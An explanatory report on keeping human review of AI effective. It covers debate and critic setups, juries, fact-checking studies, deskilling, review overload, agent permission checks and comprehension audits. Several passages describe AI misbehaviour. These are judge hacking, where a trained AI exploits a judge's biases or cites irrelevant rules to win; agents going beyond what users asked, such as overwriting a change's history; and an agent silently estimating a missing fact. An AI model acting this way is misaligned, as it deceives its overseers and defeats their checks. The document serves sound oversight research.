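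The reason debate helps is less clear. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that a single adviser misled a fixed judge more as the adviser became more capable, while accuracy with debate stayed about the same. But debate barely did better than combining several of the judge's own verdicts on randomly selected parts of the image. When the judges were trained too, debate and a single adviser worked about equally well. The opponent in a debate may mostly make the judge harder to exploit, without helping it solve problems it couldn't already solve.

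### Judge hacking and juries

*Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable mistakes. The mathematics critic did this by taking advantage of the judge's preference for long texts. Judge hacking does not require training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that in some cases, generating ten attempts and keeping the best was enough to produce it.

A human judge, such as a caseworker, may be too impressed by an exact figure or a citation, and an AI rewarded for winning could learn to supply them whether or not they are relevant. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because training would reinforce whatever arguments had won before. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to this problem. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic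 errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

A diverse jury could help because its members are less likely to share a weakness. An argument that appeals to one member's beliefs may annoy another, so a debater would do better with arguments that convince both. Adding judges doesn't achieve this by itself. In Carro's tests with AI judges, going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve any voting or discussion method. If most of the judges began with the same false belief, voting preserved it.

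Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a change that could be due to chance. In panels that combined different models and different simulated backgrounds, it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Conformity seems to explain the difference. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often (16.5 percent) than wrong ones (8.6 percent). In the mixed panels, they gave up right answers less often (11.1 percent) than wrong ones (27.8 percent). The experiment can't separate the effect of the different models from that of the different backgrounds.

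The way a jury combines its verdicts can also be a weakness. *RoPoLL*, a study of AI juries, shows that a single corrupted judge can distort the usual polling method without limit. If four judges score an answer 2 out of 10 and a faulty one returns 1,000, the average is above 200. The study proposes a way of combining scores that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury.

All of this is indirect evidence about juries of people. Each human group in Carro's study was three individuals whose judgments the researchers combined afterwards, and the debaters had not trained against them. The study also didn't test the situation that worries Voudouris and his co-authors, in which someone tries to find the arguments that would mislead the most people.

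### Choosing between a critic and a debate

For most routine files, a benefits office should probably start with a critic rather than a debate. A debate like those in Carro's study can run to 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read. The court attorneys in Los Angeles spend only four minutes on a case. A single criticism of 100 words takes about 25 seconds to read, which leaves the caseworker more time to check it.

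A debate is more useful when both sides can tell the reviewer something new, such as how two complicated rules apply to the same claim. The reviewer must still be able to check the points on which the debaters disagree. If they disagree about how generous the office should be, the reviewer can't use records to decide who is right, and the more persuasive debater may win.

Elasky and colleagues recommend a test before relying on such a system to assign rewards, and an office could adapt it. The office would use past cases with known answers to compare the critic's accuracy with that of its caseworkers, and to observe whether caseworkers open the file when the critic objects. It should also check which errors caseworkers miss. If they keep accepting refusals that cite a real but irrelevant rule, an AI trained to win their approval could learn to cite such rules. The office would then need to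 teach its staff about that mistake, or add reviewers who don't make it, before using their verdicts to train any AI.

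## Keeping reviewers and their tools effective as AI improves

A software update could undo the gains a benefits office made by testing its critic thoroughly and training its caseworkers well. If the new AI makes fewer but subtler mistakes, a caseworker who caught half of the old system's mistakes may catch only a quarter of the new one's. But the same progress makes better critics and search tools possible. *Scalable oversight*, also called amplified oversight, uses AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well unaided. It can work in the long run only if reviewers' tools improve along with the systems being reviewed.

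### The argument from improving tools

The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. Better AI models make better assistants.
2. Better assistants lead to better human judgments.
3. Those judgments improve as fast as AI outputs become harder to check.
4. The assistant does not share the errors of the system it checks.

The claim with the strongest evidence is that better models make better assistants. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten in each. Current models found the first set of errors so easily that the test was useless for comparing them. Making the errors harder to find required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. However, the test doesn't count false alarms, so a model that objected to everything would also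 score well.

The evidence that better assistants improve human judgment is mixed. Law students became more accurate with the Los Angeles court's assistant, but Colorado's tool did not help its adjudicators, and Shi and colleagues' raters caught fewer errors with help than without it. None of these results shows whether the same people would have done better with a stronger version of the tool.

The other two premises have less support. Shi and colleagues found that two leading models shared more errors with each other than with people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that training on human feedback pushes AI-written research toward looking correct to human judges, which would make its remaining errors harder for reviewers to spot.

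The break-even formula shows how much reviewers must improve to keep up with a more accurate AI. Review removes more errors than it adds only if the ratio of the false-overturn rate to the catch rate is below *e* / (1 − *e*), which is close to the AI's error rate *e* when errors are rare. If the error rate then falls to a tenth of its previous value, the limit on the ratio also falls to about a tenth.

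Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, and the AI improves from 10 errors in 1,000 outputs to one. Review would then add more errors than it removed if reviewers wrongly overturned more than about one correct output in 1,250. Even perfect detection would raise the catch rate by only a quarter, so nearly all of the improvement needed to keep review useful has to come from fewer false overturns. A tool for checking a very accurate AI must therefore stop people from making unjustified changes, as well as help them find mistakes.

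### Three waves of fact-checking

The most detailed evidence on how a tool's value changes over time comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and their majority verdict was the answer key.

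The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from a Gemini model. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

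In the first wave, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without help. The AI was right about 87.7 percent of the sentences, and individual raters about 75.1 percent. The researchers then gave people the final say on the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. On these, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. The sum works out as follows, with rounded numbers of sentences:

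| | Sentences | Right with AI alone | Right with people deciding uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more confident | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| AI less confident | 280 | 169 | 200 |
| Total | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

People thus added about 30 correct answers. The AI's other 125 errors were in sentences it was confident about, so nobody reviewed them. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been only 93.5 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new sentences may be slightly lower than 89.3 percent.

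In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tried to improve people's judgments of the uncertain sentences. They compared an unaided group with nine groups that each saw a different part or arrangement of the AI's work. On average, each group had about 72 people. For three of the groups, the results on the 280 sentences were:

| Shown to raters | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
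| Nothing | 67.3% | 61.5% | 28.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 64.0% | 20.7% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | about 45% | about 14% |

Search results with quotations selected as evidence were the only help that significantly raised accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts led raters to accept more of its correct answers but also many more of its wrong ones. Search results without the quotations made hardly any difference. Raters who saw two versions of the AI's work, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not, scored 64.9 percent, though the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance.

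Luck could also partly explain why the evidence helped. The *p*-value was 0.023, and if none of the nine forms of help had any effect, there would still be nearly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong. Raters also worked more slowly with every form of help than without it. In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus of an hour's pay to people who got at least 80 percent of their answers right. The bonus did not significantly raise accuracy, and it did not stop people from relying too much on the AI's verdicts.

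The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence and took a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was correct on 84.5 percent of the 280 uncertain sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3 percent. But the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, and they compared it with the unaided raters of the first wave, so some of the two-point gain over 89.3 percent may have come from practice.

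The third wave suggests that practice mattered a great deal. The researchers returned to the same pool of people, many of whom now had more experience of fact-checking. Unaided individuals judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent. When their majority vote decided the 280 uncertain cases, the combined accuracy was 90.3 percent. Unaided people had therefore achieved about half of the gain that came with the evidence in the second wave.

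Showing these raters the evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the verdicts and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. On the uncertain sentences, individuals with this help were right 70.0 percent of the time, versus 74.1 percent for those without it.

The study did not follow the same individuals throughout, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, the raters as a group got better while the assistant stayed the same, and its help stopped being useful. A better assistant might have remained useful, but the study did not test one.

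### What to compare a tool with

A test result applies to a particular model, group of reviewers and kind of case. If any of these changes, an office needs to test the tool again. A new model may make different mistakes, new staff may need more help, and a change in the law may bring claims of a kind that is new to both the AI and the caseworkers.

Each test also needs its own group of reviewers who work without the tool. In the third wave, raters who saw the verdicts and confidence judged 70.0 percent of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 67.3 percent for unaided raters in the second wave. An office that compared these two numbers would have concluded that the tool raised accuracy by almost three points. Comparison with the third wave's own unaided group showed that the tool lowered accuracy by about four points.

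For such a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a six-point difference, like the one between 67.3 and 73.3 percent, an office would need roughly 900 judgments in each group. Twenty caseworkers per group could supply these by judging 45 test files each. This estimate assumes that the judgments are independent, so the office would need more if some caseworkers are much better than others.

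The office should also test the parts of a tool separately, by comparing staff who use a part with a comparable group who don't. If the staff who use it do no better, that part only adds reading time. In the second wave, it would have made sense to keep the quotations and remove the verdict. By the third, even the quotations might not have been worth the extra time.

### Planted cases

Airports have long tested baggage screeners on the job. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into some of the X-ray images they review, usually 1 to 4 percent. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray again without the inserted picture.

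In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know whether the scores reflected real skill, because the inserted pictures vary in difficulty and some look unrealistic. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of the pictures looked unrealistic.

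The scores predicted how well screeners performed in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. But a screener needed about 100 test images before the score was reasonably reliable, meaning that at least 70 percent of the variation between screeners reflected real differences rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 80 percent, and ideally over 90, when a score has consequences for the individual. By the formula they use, reaching 80 percent would take about 170 images and reaching 90 percent about 390. The images also had to be hard enough, because the scores do little to distinguish better screeners from worse ones if screeners find more than about nine tenths of them.

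EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold. The airport in the study replaced at least a tenth of its test images every year, which makes it harder for screeners to pass the test from memory.

An office could use planted cases in much the same way. It would insert an error into an AI draft, let the caseworker review it, and reveal the error before the decision reached the claimant. But a caseworker reviews far fewer files than a screener does bags. If a caseworker reviews 20 files a day and 2 percent contain a planted error, collecting 100 results takes 250 working days, or about a year. A team of 20 caseworkers would collect them in about 13 working days. The office can therefore track the team's catch rate but should be slow to judge individuals. Even the team's rate is only a rough estimate after 100 results. If caseworkers catch 50 of 100 planted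 errors, their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

Occasional tests tend to overstate the catch rate, because people find more errors when errors are common. If an office plants errors all the time, as airports do, reviewers always work at the higher error rate. The planted errors then help keep reviewers alert, and the measured catch rate is closer to the rate for real errors.

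Finding good errors to plant takes some work. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) replaced some of an AI's scores for teaching videos with wrong ones. Twelve experts first scored the videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and said how much they agreed with each. The researchers had to discard eight of the 34 altered scores because the experts' own ratings were too divided or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

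The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the remaining planted scores and with 10 percent of the AI's correct ones. They noticed 55 percent of the errors that were four points off on the five-point scale, but only 29 percent of those that were two points off. If they had overridden every score they disagreed with, review would have reduced errors only where the AI was wrong more than about 18.5 percent of the time, even if they had replaced every wrong score they caught with the right one. An office that plants only glaring mistakes would think its reviewers are much better at catching errors than they are.

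An update to the AI can also make the planted errors used to test caseworkers out of date. An older system might misquote the law, while its successor quotes the law correctly but leaves out a doctor's letter. Caseworkers could then catch every planted misquotation and still not notice when a letter is missing. The best source of new test cases is therefore the real mistakes the office has recently discovered.

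Offices can test the tools separately from the people. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes two tests of an AI that looks for mistakes in research papers. People checked all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers to find out how many of the reports were false. The researchers also inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers to find out how many the AI would miss. An office needs both figures for its own mistake-finding tool.

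### Checking the approvals again

Planted cases can test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. To find others, an office can take a random sample of AI drafts that caseworkers approved and give the files to colleagues who don't know what the AI or the first caseworker decided. Approvals matter most because they contain the errors that reviewers missed, which an office would never find by re-examining only overrides.

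The second reviewer also makes mistakes, so the results need careful interpretation. Suppose 10 of 500 approved decisions are wrong, and the second reviewer catches 40 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct decisions. The second reviewer would disagree with about 14 approvals, but only four of those would be wrong, and the other six errors would be missed. A third person should therefore settle the disagreements. The office can then account for the missed errors by dividing the four confirmed errors by the 40 percent catch rate, which gives an estimate of 10 errors.

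In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) already expects organisations to set a target accuracy and an acceptable margin, document their sample sizes, and record why reviewers override the AI. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. If the AI's accuracy falls too far, staff should be able to take over the work manually.

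An office might combine these checks whenever it updates its AI:

1. Run the new version on closed cases with known answers, to estimate its error rate and see what kinds of mistakes it makes.
2. Replace planted errors that no longer resemble those mistakes.
3. Measure the catch rate and false-overturn rate on the new version's outputs, with some reviewers using the tools and others working without them.
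4. Put the three rates into the break-even formula, and withdraw any help that has stopped working.
5. Once the new version is in use, re-examine a random sample of approvals.

If reviewers now add more errors than they remove, the office could send them fewer cases, give them better tools or require stronger evidence for an override.

All of these checks depend on someone knowing the right answer. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers from experts to become harder to collect as AI improves, and point out that on some moral questions there may already be no good way to collect them.

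### Losing the skill to review

Tools can also make reviewers worse at working without them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a decline in clinicians' existing skills that occurs because automation leaves them with less independent practice. Reviewers then have less knowledge of their own to challenge the AI with and are less able to take over when it fails.

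The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

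| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without the AI, their adenoma detection rate was six percentage points lower than before they started using it (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before its introduction, although this difference could be due to chance.

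If the AI caused the decline, it could also distort tests of the AI. Someone who looked only at the later period would conclude that the AI raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent. An office therefore needs to record how well its caseworkers perform before it introduces a tool. Comparing caseworkers who use the tool with colleagues who don't shows whether it helps today, but the office needs the earlier record to tell whether both groups have got worse.

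There are good reasons to doubt that the AI was responsible. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. He also questions whether doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits.

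The patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It was largest in the two clinics with the highest initial rates, where rates might have fallen somewhat anyway if they had been unusually high by chance. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths.

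A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

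| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. But some doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last period, so the researchers could have missed a modest loss or gain.

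The two studies may be compatible. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose system breaks down for a month, but less so for one that uses AI every day and relies on doctors to notice when it is wrong.

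*Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature and found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

Regular work without AI may not be enough to prevent a decline in doctors' skills. The Polish doctors did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI in the later period. If the AI did cause the decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma when working without AI usually never finds out.

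Practice with feedback might work better. Airport screeners learn immediately whether they were right about a test image, and a benefits office could give caseworkers similar feedback using closed files. A caseworker would decide a file without the AI, then see the correct answer and the evidence for it. Two files a week at 15 minutes each would take just over 1 percent of a full-time job. The results would also show whether the team's unaided skill was declining, without putting any claimant at risk.

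New staff need this practice even more, since they may never have decided a claim without AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with the AI on, but the trial did not show that they had learned to find more polyps without it. An office that wants its future caseworkers to catch the AI's mistakes will probably have to teach them to decide claims unaided.

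## When there is too much AI output to review

Even caseworkers who can stay skilled through regular practice have limited time. If an AI produces more work every year and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers will eventually be unable to check all of it carefully, even if each item is easy to check.

### Output that doubles every year

Suppose ten programmers review the changes that an AI makes to their company's software. Together they have 100 hours a week for this, enough to spend 30 minutes on each of 200 changes. The AI's output then doubles every year while the team stays the same size. The team can keep its reviews at 30 minutes and check a smaller share of the changes, or it can check them all more quickly:

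| Year | Changes per week | Share checked at 30 minutes each | Minutes per change if the team checks all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 100% | 30 |
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 15 |
| 2 | 800 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 12.5% | about 4 |
| 4 | 3,200 | about 6% | about 2 |

If 2 percent of the changes contain an error and a 30-minute review catches half of those errors, the team at first catches two a week and misses two. After four years of 30-minute reviews, it still catches two a week but misses 62. A manager who counts only the errors that reviewers report would see no difference.

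A more accurate AI can still make as many errors if its output grows. If the error rate halved every year while output doubled, the AI would continue to make four errors a week. But by the fourth year the team would read only one change in 16, and would catch an error about once every eight weeks.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the general condition. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* the time a careful review of one output takes, and *C* the time reviewers have. Careful review of everything is possible only if

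*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Naito argues that once the volume of work persistently exceeds review capacity, review becomes nominal, meaning that approvals continue without a real check. Naito assumes that people or organisations remain accountable for errors, that review capacity grows slowly, and that anyone can submit more work with little effort.

Patent offices and scientific conferences fit this description. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. Overloaded reviewers can also hand their own work to AI. Naito cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, an AI conference, were written entirely by AI. A benefits office is better protected because the number of claims depends mostly on how many people lose their jobs, but that could change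 if claimants began using AI to file many more appeals.

Some evidence suggests that less time per item makes review worse. When patent examiners get a promotion that reduces their hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

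Hiring helps only for a while, because a workload that grows by a fixed percentage each year eventually overtakes a staff that grows by a fixed number. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling capacity lets reviewers keep up for another 2.6 years. In the example, where the workload doubles every year, hiring ten more programmers helps for only one year. Most improvements in tools are also temporary fixes. The Los Angeles court's assistant saved law students about a quarter of their time, and the same saving would let the programmers keep up for about five more months.

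Naito's conclusion depends on the review workload growing faster than review capacity. If better tools halved review time each year without making reviews less careful, ten programmers could keep up indefinitely with output that doubled each year. Nobody has shown that tools improve this fast, but Naito has not measured the growth rates either, and treats the model as an untested hypothesis.

### AI-written code

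Software is probably the best-documented case. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code as in 2024, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Someone who needed ten minutes to read a colleague's daily code in 2024 would now need seven and a half hours. Code volume is only a rough measure of the work, since an AI may write longer programs than a person would. But the volume is unlikely to shrink, since Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration "imminent".

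Some people at these companies say they have largely stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The researchers also measured human review in more than 2,000 public software projects run by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. In these projects, a programmer proposes a change, and others can examine and comment on it before it becomes part of the program. Bodkin and her colleagues compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with the nine months up to June 2026.

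Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code as before. Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36 percent of the 2024 rate for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Three times as much code with about a third as many comments per line would leave the total number of comments roughly unchanged, as one would expect if reviewers have a fixed amount of attention. This estimate is crude because it multiplies a median by an average.

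The share of changes that received a formal review hardly changed, at about 80 percent for those without signs of AI use, so an auditor who only counted reviews would have missed the decline in comments. The exception was 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter, usually with automated tools. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' changes, compared with about half in 2024. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline in comments "suggestive of reduced attention", though the code may have improved or AI tools may have caught problems first.

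### Approving an agent's actions

Early coding assistants suggested a few lines of code, which a programmer could accept or ignore. An agent fixing a bug may open dozens of files, edit some of them, install software and send the result to a shared server. If it deletes a database, reviewing the finished work is too late to prevent the damage. Many agents therefore stop and ask for permission before certain actions. This lets a person decide on each of those actions, but it can also replace one review with dozens or hundreds of small decisions a day.

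Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness.

To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while an AI check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

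The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so programmers may be more careful at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify turning on the AI check by default. It did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so their false-overturn rate can't be calculated from the study. But many users have stopped using approvals, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

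The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Plans are far less frequent than permission requests, and they let users check something they care about, whether the agent has understood what they want. The same person may therefore do more real review when asked for approval less often and about larger matters.

### Following what an agent did

Programmers can also look at the record of an agent's steps, but few seem to do so while the agent is working. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026). The developers rarely watched the agent live, and did most of their oversight either before it started, when they set limits and worked out a plan with it, or after it had finished.

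One developer said, "I read every single line." Others took shortcuts when they reviewed the finished work:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

These shortcuts save time, but agents do not always follow their plans, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. The riskiest shortcut is trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit". Asking for corrections also adds work, because an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the program, so the developer has to read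 everything again.

The interviews took place in mid-2025, mostly with Microsoft staff, and the researchers also worked there. These developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, whereas agents that work alone for hours leave a much longer record to read.

A better display might make that record easier to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six users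 noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarising the steps. People recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of what the agent had done, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

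For the third study, the researchers built a new display around that list, with links to the evidence for each point:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

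The small rise in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, but with the new one they were more confident about the 11 they missed. The new display also saved only 5 percent of their time overall. If output doubled every year, growth would use up that saving in about four weeks.

Reviewers also have to keep paying attention for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight tutors each had to review at least five conversations a week between an AI assistant and some of its 159 students. Over three months, they complained mainly that the work was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then made six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues, and a revision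 of the assistant based on the tutors' feedback.

The filter and the sharing page made the work more interesting, but the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. The researchers concluded that no interface can make up for it when a reviewer's corrections don't affect the system's behaviour. The filter also makes errors harder to measure, because the conversations that tutors find interesting are not a random sample.

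### Ways to review less

One way to stay within capacity is to require approval only for actions that are risky or hard to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends restricting what a system can do without extra authorisation and directing people's attention to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. Claude Code's automatic mode similarly lets the agent read files freely, and edit files within the project because the programmer can undo those edits. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, generally have to pass the AI check. People can also add their own limits. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an engineer runs three or four agents at once without approving their actions, but still reviews by hand any work that affects other teams.

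Sorting by risk means nobody examines the actions classed as safe, and some of them may not be. If an AI agent at a benefits office changes the line of code that sets the income limit, the office can restore the old line in seconds, but the program may already have refused hundreds of claims. The office therefore has to consider whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

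Random sampling is another option, and its great advantage is that the number of checks doesn't have to grow with output. Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen items an auditor must check to have a given chance of finding at least one failure:

| Share of items that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
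| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers are almost the same for 10,000 items as for a million, but they hold only if the auditor recognises every failure. They also rise quickly when failures are rare. If one item in 1,000 is bad, an auditor needs about 2,300 checks for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling also leaves most bad items in place. A benefits office can learn from a sample that its refusals are going wrong, but wrongly refused claimants whose files nobody sampled still lose their money.

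An office can instead have an AI review everything and pass only what it flags to a person. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Code's check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would flag about eight of them and 40 harmless ones. A person would examine about 48 actions instead of 10,000. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead unreviewed, but Anthropic's testers would have let eight or nine through at their catch rate.

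Claude Code's check usually sends a blocked action back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the check because it worried that they could lead to a bad decision. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

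Naito objects that an AI reviewer makes mistakes too, so someone has to check it. This is a reason to test the AI reviewer, but a person doesn't have to repeat all of its work. Only two of the nearly 10,000 actions it allowed were dangerous, so a random sample would probably include neither. Testing it with planted commands, like those in Anthropic's experiment, would be more practical.

The remaining option is to slow the work down. Naito proposes that institutions such as patent offices estimate how much review each submission needs from things they can count, such as claims, pages and cited references. They would admit only as much as their reviewers can handle, and the rest would wait. The estimate doesn't include quality, because judging quality would take up the reviewing time the limit is meant to save.

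A valuable application could therefore wait as long as a worthless one, and a wealthy applicant could bear the delay more easily than a poor one. In Naito's simulations, the limit kept workload within capacity for a median of three years longer than strengthening review alone did. The simulations rely on assumed growth rates, and in most of them this advantage disappeared if the limit's effect faded within about six years. Naito presents the limit as a way to gain time.

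### Comprehension audits

A company could also slow its own AI-written work to a pace at which its staff can understand it. But managers might not notice when staff fall behind, and staff have little reason to tell them. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits*, which test whether people understand the AI-made research they are responsible for. They designed the audits for leading AI companies, where AI now does much of the work of building new models.

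An audit covers one contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change in how the company trains a model, which may include the work of hundreds of agents. It would work as follows:

1. Independent auditors with long-term access to the company's code and records choose a contribution, either at random or because of warning signs such as little human review.
2. They study it without telling the people responsible.
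3. They call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at too short notice for them to learn the material first.
4. The staff explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results were. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers.
5. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

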